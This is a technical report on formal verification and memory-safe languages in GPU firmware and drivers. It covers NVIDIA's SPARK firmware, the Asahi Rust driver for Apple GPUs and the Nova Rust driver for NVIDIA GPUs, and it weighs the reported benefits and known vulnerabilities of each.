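Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA engineer, report that data-centre GPUs start the separate root-of-trust chip first, on boards that have one, then the Foundation Security Processor, the GSP and finally SEC2. The Foundation Security Processor's boot ROM checks that processor's firmware, as does the separate chip where present. On boards without that chip, the boot ROM is the only check on that firmware. AdaCore names the kinds of component that contain SPARK but not the processors they run on, so it is unclear how many of these stages use it.

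NVIDIA may have expanded its use of SPARK since 2022. *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025), Security Point Break's account of a Black Hat talk by Zabrocki and Mitic, describes the boot ROM and the separation kernel as SPARK code. AdaCore says that only parts of them are, and the writer may have left that qualification out. Bristol reports in *Proving Safety at Scale* that in the DEF CON version of the talk, Mitic advised using SPARK for the most critical parts and calling C or assembly where needed.

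### Containing the C code that remains

The separation kernel makes such a mixture defensible. RISC-V International compares it to a very basic hypervisor. It divides the software on one core into partitions that cannot interfere with each other, so engineers can verify each partition separately. It may be the isolation kernel that Buschardt worked on, although AdaCore does not name that kernel.

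On the GSP, each virtual machine that shares the GPU has its own partition. The boundaries between partitions are important because the GSP can access everything in the GPU, including the memory that holds model weights. If an attacker exploits a buffer overflow in the C firmware serving one customer, they should gain control of only that customer's partition. NVIDIA can therefore leave a large body of C in place and focus on formally verifying the small kernel underneath.

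To show that customers are isolated from each other, NVIDIA has to prove the isolation itself, not just the absence of run-time errors. A kernel can assign the same page of memory to two customers without causing a run-time error. Buschardt's proof against a model is the right kind of evidence, but its value depends on whether the model rules out such sharing. NVIDIA has not published the model with the case study.

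Calls from SPARK into C are another weak point, because GNATprove cannot check whether a C function meets its postconditions. Bristol quotes Mitic's rule that developers should test what they cannot prove.

NVIDIA is also adding protection in hardware. Zabrocki lists two RISC-V extensions that the company helped create. Pointer masking makes the processor ignore some bits of an address, so software can use them for a tag that helps detect memory errors. IOPMP restricts which areas of memory a device can access. The talk also covers future use of memory tagging and of control-flow integrity, which stops an attacker from diverting a program to code of their choice. Proved SPARK code would seldom need most of these protections. Evidently, NVIDIA either expects to have C on these cores for a long time or does not want to rely on its proofs alone.

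### How far to trust the reported benefits

Most of the public information about results comes from AdaCore's case study, which consists largely of interviews with NVIDIA staff. As the vendor, AdaCore had good reason to pick a satisfied customer. The case study contains no defect counts from before or after the switch, and its only comparison with equivalent C code covers size and speed but not bugs. It also attributes one quotation to two different people, which suggests careless editing at the least.

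The claim about speed is the easiest to believe. Buschardt compared equivalent modules in both languages and found SPARK's machine code almost identical to C's. GNAT also shares its code generator with GCC, a widely used C compiler. Still, this is one engineer's account of his own modules. The other two managers whose teams AdaCore describes were using SPARK for new components, so they had no C version to compare.

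James Xu, who manages GPU software security at NVIDIA, told AdaCore that about 70% of common CVEs cannot occur in SPARK. He seems to have based this on lists of typical errors, since he also describes crossing out large parts of MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. The figure does not show that 70% of the bugs in NVIDIA's firmware disappeared, and boot firmware may have an unusual mix of bugs, with more logic errors in deciding what to trust. It also does not measure what proof adds to memory safety, because Rust would exclude many of the same errors.

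Xu goes a little too far in saying that auditors can skip reading the code line by line for misused pointers and overflowing indexes. That is fair for code in which GNATprove has proved every check, but an auditor would still want to read every justification and `pragma Assume`, the contracts on C functions, and any C code that shares memory with SPARK.

Xu had expected development to take twice as long as in C, but later called the delay "a minor annoyance", on the condition that teams apply SPARK to small, well-isolated and valuable pieces of code. NVIDIA chose such pieces, so its experience is a poor guide to how much work it would take to convert the whole GSP firmware. Proving what code does also seems to have been much harder at first than proving only that it cannot fail. Buschardt described his first attempts to prove non-trivial algorithms as "disastrous", though he later became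 an enthusiast.

Sundaram's *Maximum Security Vision*, NVIDIA's post about the 2019 announcement, contains an earlier and larger figure, savings of nearly 40% in cost and time. That figure comes from the consultancy VDC Research and refers to industries such as aerospace and cars, not to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's staff could directly observe a commercial benefit. Buschardt said that customers examine the security of his system closely, and that a proof lets him move the discussion on to other questions. He found SPARK code easier to sell. This is credible, but customers' confidence does not measure how many bugs the code has.

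AdaCore's *Investing in SPARK*, a later paper about NVIDIA's automotive software, repeats several of Xu's remarks and promises an "exceptionally low defect density", again without a number. By then NVIDIA had years of bug reports for both its C and its SPARK firmware, so it could probably compare their defect densities.

Outsiders cannot easily tell from NVIDIA's security bulletins which firmware is written in SPARK. In November 2025 the company disclosed flaws in the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer whose name is unrelated to the language. stack.watch's *NVIDIA DGX Spark GB10 Firmware SROOT Vulnerability* (2025) describes one in which firmware processes input data improperly. MITRE's *CVE-2025-33190* (2025) lists another from the same bulletin as an out-of-bounds write. Neither entry identifies the programming language. An out-of-bounds write in fully proved SPARK code would mean that one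 of the proof's assumptions had failed, so the code with that flaw was more likely written in C. Improper input processing could occur in either language.

### An attack that the proof does not cover

NVIDIA's own offensive security researchers carried out the closest thing to an independent test. They examined SPARK as a target and then attacked firmware written in it. *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) describes how they decompiled the firmware, reconstructing readable code from the machine code that GNAT had produced. The weakness they later presented was in the definition of the RISC-V architecture, not in the SPARK code.

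When a processor meets an exceptional event, such as an invalid instruction, it can trap, which means it interrupts the program and jumps to a handler. A register holds the handler's address, which software normally sets early in the boot process. Matrosov and Zabrocki (2021) reported in *Glitching RISC-V chips* that the RISC-V specification was ambiguous about this register. According to MITRE's *CVE-2021-1104*, the specification did not define the register's initial state. If a trap occurs before software has set the address, the processor may jump to an unintended location.

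This hardly matters in normal operation, because correct boot code should not cause a trap so early. But an attacker with physical access can cause one by fault injection, which means disturbing the chip, for instance through its power supply, until it malfunctions. Matrosov showed how the team had done this to an NVIDIA chip.

GNATprove could not have found the problem because it assumes that the processor executes the program as written. Under that assumption, code without run-time errors never needs a handler for them. The injected fault causes a trap that nothing in the source code would trigger, and the processor stops executing the program. More contracts would not have helped, because even a platinum-level proof depends on the same assumption.

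The problem has to be addressed at a lower level, where chip designers can give the register a safe starting value and programmers can set it in the very first instructions to shorten the period of risk. NVIDIA assigned the CVE number, but MITRE's record lists the affected product as the register defined by RISC-V, in all versions. OpenCVE's *CVE-2021-1104* (2021) lists information disclosure and data tampering among the possible effects.

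Only people with access to the server, such as a data-centre employee or the owner of rented hardware, can disturb a chip's power supply; an attacker on the internet cannot. Someone who places model weights on another company's GPUs would have to consider the people with that access.

Moy, who runs static analysis at AdaCore, was struck that the researchers had to look beyond the software to find a vulnerability. AdaCore's *NVIDIA Security Team* (2022) refers readers to the same talk for the results of the 2018 pilot. The episode is some evidence for SPARK, since skilled attackers with inside access found a hardware problem instead of a software one. It is weaker evidence than AdaCore implies, because neither post gives how much code the researchers examined or how long they spent on it, and a company has little reason to present its own software bugs at a hacker conference.

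### A published process for car software

NVIDIA's automotive business has provided the most detailed public account of how to use SPARK rigorously. NVIDIA used Ada and SPARK for some of the most critical parts of DriveOS, its operating system for self-driving cars. In June 2025, NVIDIA and AdaCore announced that they would freely release a process for developing such software, according to Elektor's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA* (2025).

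ISO 26262 sorts the requirements for car software into four levels, from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. Flaherty, in *Nvidia drives Ada and SPARK into driverless cars*, reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD certified DriveOS to ASIL D on NVIDIA's Orin chip. He also writes that NVIDIA developed DriveOS "with 7m lines of codes using SPARK". That must be the size of the whole system, because 7 million lines of SPARK would come to 140,000 for each of the fifty or so SPARK developers NVIDIA had in 2022.

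The process covers more than the absence of run-time errors. According to NVIDIA, engineers write safety requirements as SPARK contracts so that GNATprove can check the code against them. But NVIDIA also lets engineers verify all or part of a software unit by other means, so a component can comply with the process without any formal proof.

The process applies only to units written entirely in Ada. Other parts of the system can use C and C++, and their interface with Ada depends on the assumptions about C code described earlier. The process does not cover software architecture, concurrency, or the porting of C code, although NVIDIA ported C code in its pilot. For concurrency, NVIDIA assumes that the architects have already ensured that no two simultaneous SPARK calls conflict over the same object.

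GNATprove does not detect stack overflow, so NVIDIA assumes a guard region beside each task's stack. Any access to this region stops the program before the stack can overwrite other data. As with a Rust panic, a memory error becomes a loss of service. NVIDIA's process therefore assumes that no availability requirement is stricter than ASIL B, although other requirements may go up to ASIL D.

NVIDIA warns that the document does not represent its current internal process, and that TÜV SÜD's review of the first version does not guarantee that TÜV SÜD endorses it. ISO 26262 does not apply to GPUs in data centres, but some of the work may still reach them, since NVIDIA reuses its separation kernel and other firmware components across products. The document is good evidence that NVIDIA has thought hard about what a proof does not establish, but readers can infer little from it about how the company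 checks the firmware on a GPU that runs language models.

### Proof without SPARK

NVIDIA's engineers knew of Rust but preferred SPARK. Replying to Fer's Ada forum post *NVIDIA publishes SPARK Process to meet ISO-26262 requirements*, a reader recalled an NVIDIA presentation that rated SPARK as safer than Rust. That was a reasonable view for boot firmware in 2018, because SPARK had mature tools for proving that a program would not stop on a run-time error, whereas a Rust program panics when it fails a bounds check.

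The difference is shrinking. In November 2026, AdaCore and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University announced a collaboration on formal verification of Rust (Barker, 2026, *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust*). It builds on Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. NVIDIA has little reason to rewrite firmware it has already proved, but a team starting today might be able to prove its code without learning Ada.

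## The Asahi driver for Apple GPUs

Asahi Lina's driver for the M1 and M2 was the first Linux GPU driver in Rust. She wrote it for Asahi Linux, a community project that ports Linux to Macs with Apple's own chips. NVIDIA's engineers write both their firmware and the driver that controls it, but Lina had to write a driver for firmware that Apple has never documented.

Presumably few companies serve large models from Macs, so the driver itself protects few valuable weights. It matters because drivers for other GPUs increasingly face the same problem of having to exchange complicated data structures with closed firmware. *A Rusty Odyssey* (Canal, 2025) lists NVIDIA's GSP alongside similar processors in Apple, Arm and AMD GPUs, and notes that vendors keep moving work such as scheduling and power management onto these processors.

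### Firmware that checks nothing

Apple's GPUs contain an ARM64 processor that runs Apple's own real-time operating system. Asahi Lina (2022), in *Tales of the M1 GPU*, explains that this firmware does everything from power management to fault recovery. Even the macOS driver never accesses the GPU hardware directly. It writes data structures into memory that it shares with the firmware, which then operates the hardware.

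The initialization data alone has almost 1,000 fields, and Lina had not worked out what all of them do. A rendering command contains pointers to image buffers, helper programs and a "microsequence", which is a list of smaller commands that the firmware interprets. A microsequence can include loops and arithmetic. The driver has to manage more than 100 data structures, many of which point to one another.

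The firmware does not check any of this. A bad pointer makes it either crash, which forces the user to reboot the whole machine, or overwrite whatever is at that address. The firmware also uses the same page tables as the GPU, so memory mapped for the GPU is also mapped for the firmware.

Because of this, the kernel driver cannot let applications write these structures themselves. All applications' structures share one address space with the firmware's own data, so one program could break another's rendering. On NVIDIA GPUs, the user-mode driver submits most work without involving the kernel. The Asahi kernel driver has to build every command itself, so there is more room for bugs, and a safer language protects more of the traffic than it would on an NVIDIA GPU.

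### Why Lina chose Rust

When Lina started on the kernel driver in April 2022, Alyssa Rosenzweig had already written much of the user-space driver. Rosenzweig (2025) recalls that it ran on macOS but still needed a kernel driver to run on Linux. Lina first wrote a prototype in Python. It ran on a second computer and controlled the Mac over USB, so she could reboot the Mac after each crash and try again quickly.

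She learned from the prototype that two things would be hard in C. The first was tracking the lifetime of every GPU object by hand, since any mistake could cause a random crash or a security vulnerability. The second was supporting several firmware versions, because Apple changes the structures between releases. Adding a second version to the prototype had taken more than 100 changes. In Python, she could make a field depend on the version number, but in C she would have needed workarounds such as compiling the whole driver several times with different settings.

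Phoronix's *Asahi Linux May Pursue Writing Apple Silicon GPU Driver In Rust* quotes her reasons at the time: safety, better metaprogramming (code that generates code) and general expressiveness. She had little experience with Rust, and Linux had not yet officially accepted it, so she tested the idea with a toy version of her object model in an ordinary Rust program. Experienced Rust developers helped her.

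Lina began writing the Rust driver on 18 August 2022. It rendered its first cube on 24 September and ran a full desktop a few days later. Asahi Linux released it to users in December. Five weeks to a first render is fast for a driver this complex, but she already had a working design in Python, so it is hard to say how much Rust sped up development.

### Keeping a structure alive while the firmware uses it

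The Rust compiler treats an address that only the firmware will dereference as a number, so Rust's ownership rules don't cover the firmware's use of that memory. If the driver freed a buffer while a firmware structure still contained its address, ordinary Rust would not report an error.

Lina's solution was to give each object two halves. Rust owns one half, and the firmware reads the other. Simplified, with shortened names, the code for a job looks like this:

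```rust
struct Job {                              // Rust owns this half
    commands: GpuArray<u8>,
}

struct RawJob<'a> {                       // the firmware reads this half
    commands: GpuPointer<'a, &'a [u8]>,
}

let object = allocator.new_object(
    Job { commands },
    |job| RawJob { commands: job.commands.gpu_pointer() },
)?;
```

The buffer `commands` moves into `Job`, so no other part of the driver can free it. `new_object` then lends `Job` to the small function on the next line, which fills in the firmware's half. The lifetime `'a` ties each pointer in `RawJob` to that loan. If the function inserted the address of a temporary buffer, the compiler would reject it, because that buffer might be freed before the job is. When the driver drops `object`, both halves are freed together, so the job can never outlive its commands.

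The compiler still cannot determine when the firmware has finished with a job, so the driver has to keep the object until the firmware sends a message that the command has completed or failed. If the driver dropped the object too early, the code would compile, but the firmware would read freed memory. Some structures also need links that ownership cannot express. For these, *drm/asahi* (Asahi Lina, 2023) uses weak pointers, which hold an address without keeping the target alive.

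The definitions could also be wrong, since Lina had inferred them by watching macOS. If the firmware's version of a structure is longer than the driver's, the firmware will write past the end of the memory the driver allocated for it. The driver has debugging options to catch this. One fills the space after each object with a marker byte, 0x93, and logs a warning if any of those bytes have changed by the time the driver frees the object. Another places each object at the end of a memory page, so that reading too far causes a fault. This second option slows the driver a great deal, and Lina warned that it can also trigger bugs in the firmware. Much like the testing tools a C programmer would use, these options catch only errors that occur during a test.

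Asahi Lina (2023), in *Rust DRM subsystem abstractions (& preview AGX driver)*, calls the result "partial firmware-ABI safety", where the ABI is the binary layout of the shared structures. That seems fair, because the types rule out a common way to create a dangling pointer, but the driver must still get the timing and layout right.

### One definition, five layouts

To handle the different firmware versions, Lina wrote a macro, which is code that generates other code before compilation. This is a shortened version of a structure that Canal shows, the command for the part of rendering that computes pixels:

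```rust
struct RunFragment<'a> {
    tag: CommandType,
    #[ver(V >= V13_0B4)]
    counter: U64,                         // newer firmware only
    vm_slot: u32,
    microsequence: GpuPointer<'a, &'a [u8]>,
    #[ver(G < G14X)]
    job_params1: JobParameters1::ver<'a>, // older GPUs
    #[ver(G >= G14X)]
    registers: RegisterArray,             // newer GPUs
    // ... many more fields
}
```

`V` is the firmware version and `G` is the GPU generation. The `counter` field takes up eight bytes, so if the driver sent it to old firmware, every later field would be eight bytes past where the firmware expects it. The firmware would then read the wrong bytes as the microsequence's address and follow that address without checking it.

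The macro turns this one definition into five structures, one for each supported combination of firmware and GPU. The compiler checks each separately, so code that uses `counter` with old firmware does not compile. By March 2023, the driver had more than 3,000 lines of such definitions.

C drivers have the same problem. Canal's example is AMD's driver, which lists eleven separate header fields for the versions of just two pieces of firmware. The Asahi developers can compare the languages directly because they also maintain a non-Rust display driver that has to handle changing Apple firmware. According to Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* for Linux 6.19, they plan to rewrite it in Rust, and the reason they give is better handling of firmware versions, not memory safety. They have put this off because the Rust interfaces for display drivers are not yet in the official Linux source.

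### What the developers say about bugs

Lina wrote in 2022 that the Asahi driver ran stably when several applications started using the GPU at once, apart from a few logic bugs and one problem in the core of the memory management code, which she had to fix. A new driver usually breaks at this point because simultaneous use exposes race conditions and use-after-free bugs.

She did report a memory-safety bug in one of her own abstractions, where the driver could free an allocator before the memory it had allocated. This is the same kind of mistake as freeing a PCI driver's structure while the kernel still has a pointer to it. She thinks such bugs are easier to find in Rust because each one belongs to a particular piece of code, so a reviewer doesn't have to think about the whole driver.

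By March 2023, the driver had been in use for about three months. Lina reported "lots of users" and no oopses (the kernel's reports of serious internal errors), though there had been a couple of reports of firmware crashes. The driver had also survived running out of memory and fuzzing (feeding it malformed input) through its user-space interface, and had run for more than 40 days without a restart.

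This account comes from Lina, who wrote the driver, and nobody has measured the same driver in C. Lina does not say how many users there were or how long the fuzzing ran. Desktop users also rarely attack their own machines, so bugs that need hostile input could have gone unnoticed. An out-of-bounds read that leaks data may not cause an oops. The absence of oopses is still evidence about crashes, because a failed bounds check in Rust would normally have caused an oops too.

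Rust did not prevent every serious bug. The driver mishandled memory buffers from other devices and deadlocked when it had finished with one. The Asahi developers found this while investigating complaints about webcam applications. The compiler did not catch the bug because a deadlock does not violate memory safety.

The first released version of the driver did not use Linux's shared job scheduler, which is written in C. Asahi Lina later added it to make the driver faster. In *Paving the Road to Vulkan on Asahi Linux*, she reports that she found two memory-safety bugs in the scheduler and that these had been causing kernel oopses for Rosenzweig and other developers. In the mailing-list thread *drm/scheduler*, she wrote that every oops the team had seen so far came from the scheduler, not the driver.

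### The dispute over the job scheduler

The scheduler belongs to the Direct Rendering Manager (DRM), the Linux subsystem for GPU drivers. Applications send it jobs, and it holds each one until the jobs it depends on are complete. It tracks completion with fences, objects that signal when a piece of work is done. *Whither the Apple AGX graphics driver?* (Corbet, 2024) describes the result as a complicated mesh of objects whose lifetime rules are poorly documented.

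Suppose a driver destroys a scheduler while the GPU is still working on one of its jobs. The job is still on the scheduler's list, and the kernel is set to notify the scheduler when the job's fence signals. When the GPU finishes, the notification goes to memory that the kernel has already freed. Similarly, if another program still holds a fence from that scheduler and requests the fence's name, the kernel looks for the name in the freed scheduler.

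Most C drivers rarely face this, because they create one scheduler when the machine starts and destroy it only when someone removes the GPU. The Asahi driver creates and destroys schedulers constantly. Lina proposed that the scheduler detach and free any remaining jobs when a driver destroys it, and she fixed the problem with the fence's name separately. Her changes added 99 lines, 58 of them documentation.

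Christian König, who maintains the scheduler, rejected both changes. He argued that a driver should never destroy a scheduler that still has jobs, so the fault lay with the Asahi driver. He told Lina in March 2023 that "cleaning up incorrect API use is clearly something we don't want here". This is a normal position for the maintainer of shared C code, because cleaning up after a faulty driver could hide the driver's bug, and every other driver would have to include the extra code.

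Lina objected that the compiler cannot check a rule such as "wait for all jobs first", so a wrapper that relied on it would not be safe. Marking the wrapper's functions as unsafe would have required each Rust driver to follow the same unwritten rules as a C driver. Enforcing the rule inside the wrapper, she said, would have meant duplicating much of the scheduler.

Developers also disagreed about the usual remedy, reference counting, which keeps an object alive as long as anything refers to it. Another developer in the *drm/scheduler* thread warned that this can keep objects alive indefinitely. A job queue keeps an address space alive, which keeps all its buffers alive, and each crash wastes more memory. Lina replied that reference counting had worked well for her driver, and that Rust at least prevents programmers from forgetting to release a reference on a rarely used error path. Her reply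 doesn't fully answer the objection, since a program can leak memory without breaking any of Rust's safety rules.

Lina had the better case on the facts about the scheduler. Posting as Hoshino Lina, she said that the first C driver she checked, Panfrost for Arm GPUs, had the same bugs. The bugs stayed hidden because people rarely unplug a GPU. *GPU Job Scheduling in DRM*, a later set of conference slides, marks a possible use-after-free in the scheduler's own code. It also lists job lifetimes under "Unsolvable Problems", because the driver allocates each job but the scheduler frees it. The slides credit König with the idea of reducing the scheduler to a simple queue.

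Corbet found no sign that anyone was trying to keep Rust out of DRM. He thought König and Lina had different goals, and that König never really addressed hers. Lina eventually decided to write her own, simpler scheduler in Rust. According to Canal, by September 2025 other developers were fixing undefined behaviour and leaks in the C scheduler, and a new Rust scheduler was in development.

### Waiting for Rust interfaces

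Linux had almost none of the Rust interfaces that a GPU driver needs, which was a larger obstacle than the scheduler dispute. Lina had to write abstractions for devices, open files, GPU memory, address ranges, fences and more before her driver could use DRM safely. The scheduler dispute attracted the most attention, but it no longer blocked the driver once Lina had decided to replace the scheduler.

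In March 2023 she posted these abstractions for review together with the driver. The series had 20,569 lines, 16,738 of them in the driver. She hoped to get the abstractions into Linux 6.5 and the driver into 6.6. But other developers first had to agree on more basic Rust support that her code needed elsewhere in the kernel, including a way to represent a hardware device.

Eighteen months later, Lina said the driver was essentially ready to merge once Linux had Rust support for platform devices, the kind built into a chip. She was too burned out from dealing with kernel maintainers to do that work herself. She also predicted that Nova, the Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs, would not work in official Linux before her driver was merged.

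Nova's developers instead merged a stub, a driver that does very little, and extended it in the official source as each interface became available. Canal thinks this approach is part of the reason Rust succeeded in DRM. Developers of Tyr, a Rust driver for Arm GPUs, also took this approach. Starting from a stub gives reviewers small pieces to read and ensures that each new interface has a driver that uses it. Asahi Linux already had a large, complete driver with users who depended on it, so it could not easily start again from a stub. Its work still helped the later drivers, since other developers have revised and merged several of Lina's abstractions.

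### The user-space interface goes in without the driver

Applications reach Apple's GPU through Mesa, a collection of open-source user-space graphics drivers. Rosenzweig's driver was part of Mesa, but Mesa could not enable it for ordinary users until the Linux maintainers had accepted its interface to the kernel driver. The maintainers promise never to break such an interface once it is official, so a bad design would be permanent. Lina therefore held the kernel driver back in 2022 until she knew what Vulkan, a modern graphics standard, would require.

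Rosenzweig and Janne Grunau, who maintains the project's kernel, prepared the interface for submission in early 2025. In the patch *drm* (2025), an application describes its work in a single block of data without pointers, and the kernel copies the block all at once. This was meant to make the GPU easier to use from virtual machines. It should also help security, because an application has less chance to change a value after the driver has checked it.

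In May 2025, the DRM maintainers merged the interface without the driver. According to the merge message in *History log of /linux/rust/kernel/drm/gem/mod.rs*, this would unblock Mesa while the driver was "trapped behind rust enablement". Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2025) for Linux 6.15 calls it a one-off exception and the only time Linux has accepted a graphics driver's interface separately. In return, the developers had to promise that the driver would follow.

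The exception helped users by letting Fedora Asahi Remix, the project's version of Fedora Linux, switch to the standard Mesa packages. The switch came in its April 2026 release, according to Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* for Linux 7.0. The exception did nothing to advance review of the Rust code, and may have made that review slightly less urgent, since Mesa no longer depends on it.

### Fewer developers and a larger driver

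The project lost several of the people who knew the driver best. By September 2024, Lina was no longer actively working to merge it. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Brings Apple Silicon Improvements in the Linux 6.17 Cycle* mentions that the project's lead developer stepped away in 2025. Rosenzweig left in August of that year. Much of the remaining work on the GPU driver fell to Grunau, who was also responsible for updating the project's other patches for each new kernel.

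Meanwhile, the driver had grown to 21,000 lines by early 2026, not counting the Rust abstractions that Asahi Linux still had to maintain separately. That was about a quarter of the 83,000 lines by which the project's kernel differed from official Linux. Grunau had begun preparing to submit the driver by adding support for it to IGT, the test suite for DRM drivers. The developers said the code still needed cleaning up and that they expected a long review.

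As of November 2026, the driver is still outside official Linux. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) for Linux 7.3 lists two major drivers that the project submitted for review in the latest cycle, one for audio and one for video decoding. The video decoder and its related changes total about 13,000 lines and had been in the project's own kernel for barely three months. The GPU driver has been there for almost four years, so size alone does not explain the delay. Missing interfaces are also becoming a weaker reason for it, since Collabora's *Upstreaming Tyr* (2026) reports that Tyr now starts an Arm GPU's firmware using Rust abstractions from official Linux.

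Asahi Linux has officially supported M3 Macs since September 2026, but Asahi Linux's *M2* (2026) warned users not to expect fast 3D graphics on them. A new group of contributors has had to reverse-engineer the M3's GPU because it differs greatly from the M1's and M2's, and by November they had drawn a triangle with it.

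## Nova, the Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs in Linux

Nova's developers avoided the Asahi project's long wait by starting from a stub in official Linux, but official Linux now contains an unfinished driver. As of December 2026, Nova can start an NVIDIA GPU and exchange messages with its firmware, but it cannot run programs on the GPU. Companies that serve language models from Linux machines still need NVIDIA's own C driver.

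### Why Red Hat started a new driver

Linux already had an open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs, Nouveau, which dates from about 2009. Its developers had to reverse-engineer much of the hardware, and Rust for Linux describes the code as relatively difficult to maintain. On newer GPUs, the GSP firmware handles most of the details they worked out, and a driver can send requests to that firmware. Nouveau's maintainers concluded that a driver for these GPUs alone could be much simpler. Nova therefore supports only Turing (the GeForce RTX 20 series) and later, and leaves older cards to Nouveau.

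Red Hat announced Nova in March 2024, according to *Nvidia Driver Written in Rust Could Arrive With Linux Kernel 6.15* (Rudra, 2025). In *Journey of a C Kernel Engineer Starting a Rust Driver Project* (Krummrich, 2024), Danilo Krummrich, who led the project at Red Hat, explained why he chose Rust. Besides memory safety, he mentioned that the GSP's interface is "entirely unstable" and that Rust macros make it easier to keep up with the changes. Lina also had to deal with an unstable interface in Apple's firmware.

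Krummrich first had to settle some questions about the rest of the kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, proposed keeping the driver registration code in C, but agreed to a Rust version after the two met at a conference in 2024. The preparations also exposed a bug in existing C code, where a function that resizes memory blocks could leave old data in space it should have filled with zeros.

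Krummrich's 2024 slides list five contributors, none of them from NVIDIA. A year later, NVIDIA engineers led or co-led all five sessions of the *Nova GPU Workshop* at the Linux Plumbers Conference. They also wrote most of the code that starts the GSP. In *Linux kernel stable tree (mirror)*, five NVIDIA engineers account for 45 of the latest 49 non-merge changes to Nova's core up to February 2026. According to *Nova Test Branch*, developers can test patches on a cluster of NVIDIA GPUs before submitting them. NVIDIA's engineers can presumably also ask the colleagues who wrote the firmware what it expects, which Lina had to infer for Apple's firmware.

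### Four parts, and what runs on the host

The Linux kernel documentation page *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers* describes two drivers. nova-core starts the GSP and communicates with it. nova-drm builds on nova-core and provides the DRM interface that applications use.

Two more parts are for servers that divide a GPU among several virtual machines. The first, the vGPU manager, creates virtual GPUs (vGPUs) using SR-IOV, a PCI feature that lets one device appear as several, and VFIO, the Linux framework for handing a device to a virtual machine. The second uses fwctl, a standard Linux interface through which programs send commands to a device's firmware. Wang explains in *gpu* that an administrator's software must upload definitions of the available vGPU types through fwctl before creating any vGPUs.

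On such a server, the host needs nova-core and the vGPU manager but not nova-drm. Each virtual machine runs its own copies of nova-core and nova-drm on its virtual GPU. Rust for Linux gives stability as the reason, since a crash on the host is far worse than a crash in one virtual machine. The arrangement should also help security. Applications send most of their requests to nova-drm, so an attacker who exploits a bug there gains control of one virtual machine and still has to break out of it.

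An attacker trying to break out of a virtual machine could target the GSP, which serves all the virtual machines and runs firmware that Rust does not protect. Programs on the host can also reach that firmware through fwctl. Nova can check the size and type of each command, but the firmware has to parse the contents.

The developers also use Rust to keep the parts separate. In their conference talk *Nova*, Krummrich and Hubbard (2026) describe how types and ownership enforce the boundaries at compile time. For example, nova-drm reaches nova-core through a handle that the compiler does not let it keep after nova-core is gone. Other boundaries need ordinary checks, such as the one Hubbard added to make nova-core refuse virtual GPUs on the host so that VFIO can claim them.

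### Finding the device

When Linux finds a PCI device, it looks for a driver that lists the device's identifiers and calls that driver's `probe` function. A list entry can carry extra data, such as the settings for one model. C stores this as a plain number, and the driver turns it back into a pointer:

```c
struct sample_info *info = (struct sample_info *)id->driver_data;
```

The compiler cannot check whether the number points to a `sample_info`, or to anything at all. In the Rust version on Krummrich's slides, the list contains typed values, and `probe` receives an `Option<&Info>`. The driver must handle the case of no data before using the value.

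nova-core then maps the GPU's registers into the kernel's address space. In Krummrich's early version, the type of this window included its size, 16 MiB, so the compiler could reject a fixed offset beyond the end. His slides also show the compiler refusing to let him share the window between threads, because he had wrapped it in a type that is not safe to share.

Each register has its own type, with methods for its fields. This shortened code from 2025 reads an address that is split across two registers:

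```rust
let low  = regs::NV_PFB_NISO_FLUSH_SYSMEM_ADDR::read(bar).adr_39_08();
let high = regs::NV_PFB_NISO_FLUSH_SYSMEM_ADDR_HI::read(bar).adr_63_40();
```

The first line returns bits 8 to 39 of the address, and the second returns bits 40 to 63. The programmer does not have to write masks by hand each time, but someone still has to define every register correctly. Nova's developers had used the wrong flush registers on Hopper, and the safe Rust code still compiled. *History log of /linux/drivers/gpu/nova-core/vgpu.rs* lists the fix among the changes for Linux 7.3.

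An administrator can detach the driver while a program still has the device file open, and any later access to the registers would be a use-after-free. According to *History log of /linux/drivers/gpu/nova-core/driver.rs*, the Rust code for drivers owns the data that `probe` creates, keeps it only until the driver detaches, and guarantees that nova-drm detaches before nova-core.

Since Linux 7.3, every ioctl to a Rust graphics driver starts by obtaining a guard, which proves that the device is still there. If the device is gone, the program gets an error. Otherwise, the driver can use the device's data, but the compiler does not let it keep a reference to that data after the guard ends. C drivers can use the same kernel mechanism, but the programmer must remember to use it.

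### Loading and authenticating the firmware

NVIDIA's hardware and signed boot programs check the GSP firmware, so Nova does not have to verify signatures. On Hopper and Blackwell, nova-core sends the Foundation Security Processor the location of the first program for the GSP. On older chips, nova-core finds a signed program called FWSEC in the video BIOS, the firmware stored on the card. FWSEC sets aside a protected region of GPU memory, and another signed program, the booter, loads the GSP firmware into it. A bug in Nova could stop the GPU from starting, but should not be able to make it accept unsigned firmware.

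Nova still has to parse the video BIOS and the firmware files, which requires the same sort of offset and length arithmetic as `Copy_Section`. Since Linux 7.3, the firmware files have consisted of tagged blocks, each with its own length. If a length runs past the end of the file, safe Rust code returns an error or panics, whereas C code without a check would read the memory after it.

The nova-core driver used a Rust feature called `FromBytes` to treat raw bytes as a structure. The programmer declares that every combination of bytes is a valid value of the structure, and this declaration is unsafe because the compiler does not check it. Alexandre Courbot, an NVIDIA engineer, converted three video BIOS parsers to `FromBytes` in November 2025, replacing 28 lines in one parser with 12. Linux 7.3 moved this parsing to zerocopy, a library that can check such declarations at compile time.

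The GPU fetches firmware from the host's memory itself, through direct memory access (DMA). Nova has the same problem here as the Asahi driver, because the compiler cannot determine when the GPU has finished with a buffer. The changes for Linux 7.3 included fixes to keep several start-up buffers alive long enough. For Linux 7.4, the developers tied DMA buffers to the period in which the driver controls the device. The compiler can now reject code that would keep a buffer beyond this period, but not code that frees one too soon.

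### Starting the GSP

nova-core must assign regions of GPU memory to the firmware, its working memory and other uses before starting the GSP. An arithmetic mistake could make two regions overlap. Rust's `as` operator is a particular risk because it silently drops any bits that do not fit. For example, converting 4,294,967,312 to a 32-bit number with `as` gives 16. Courbot added conversions that compile only if they always preserve the value, and used them to replace `as` in ten files. He justified the remaining uses in comments.

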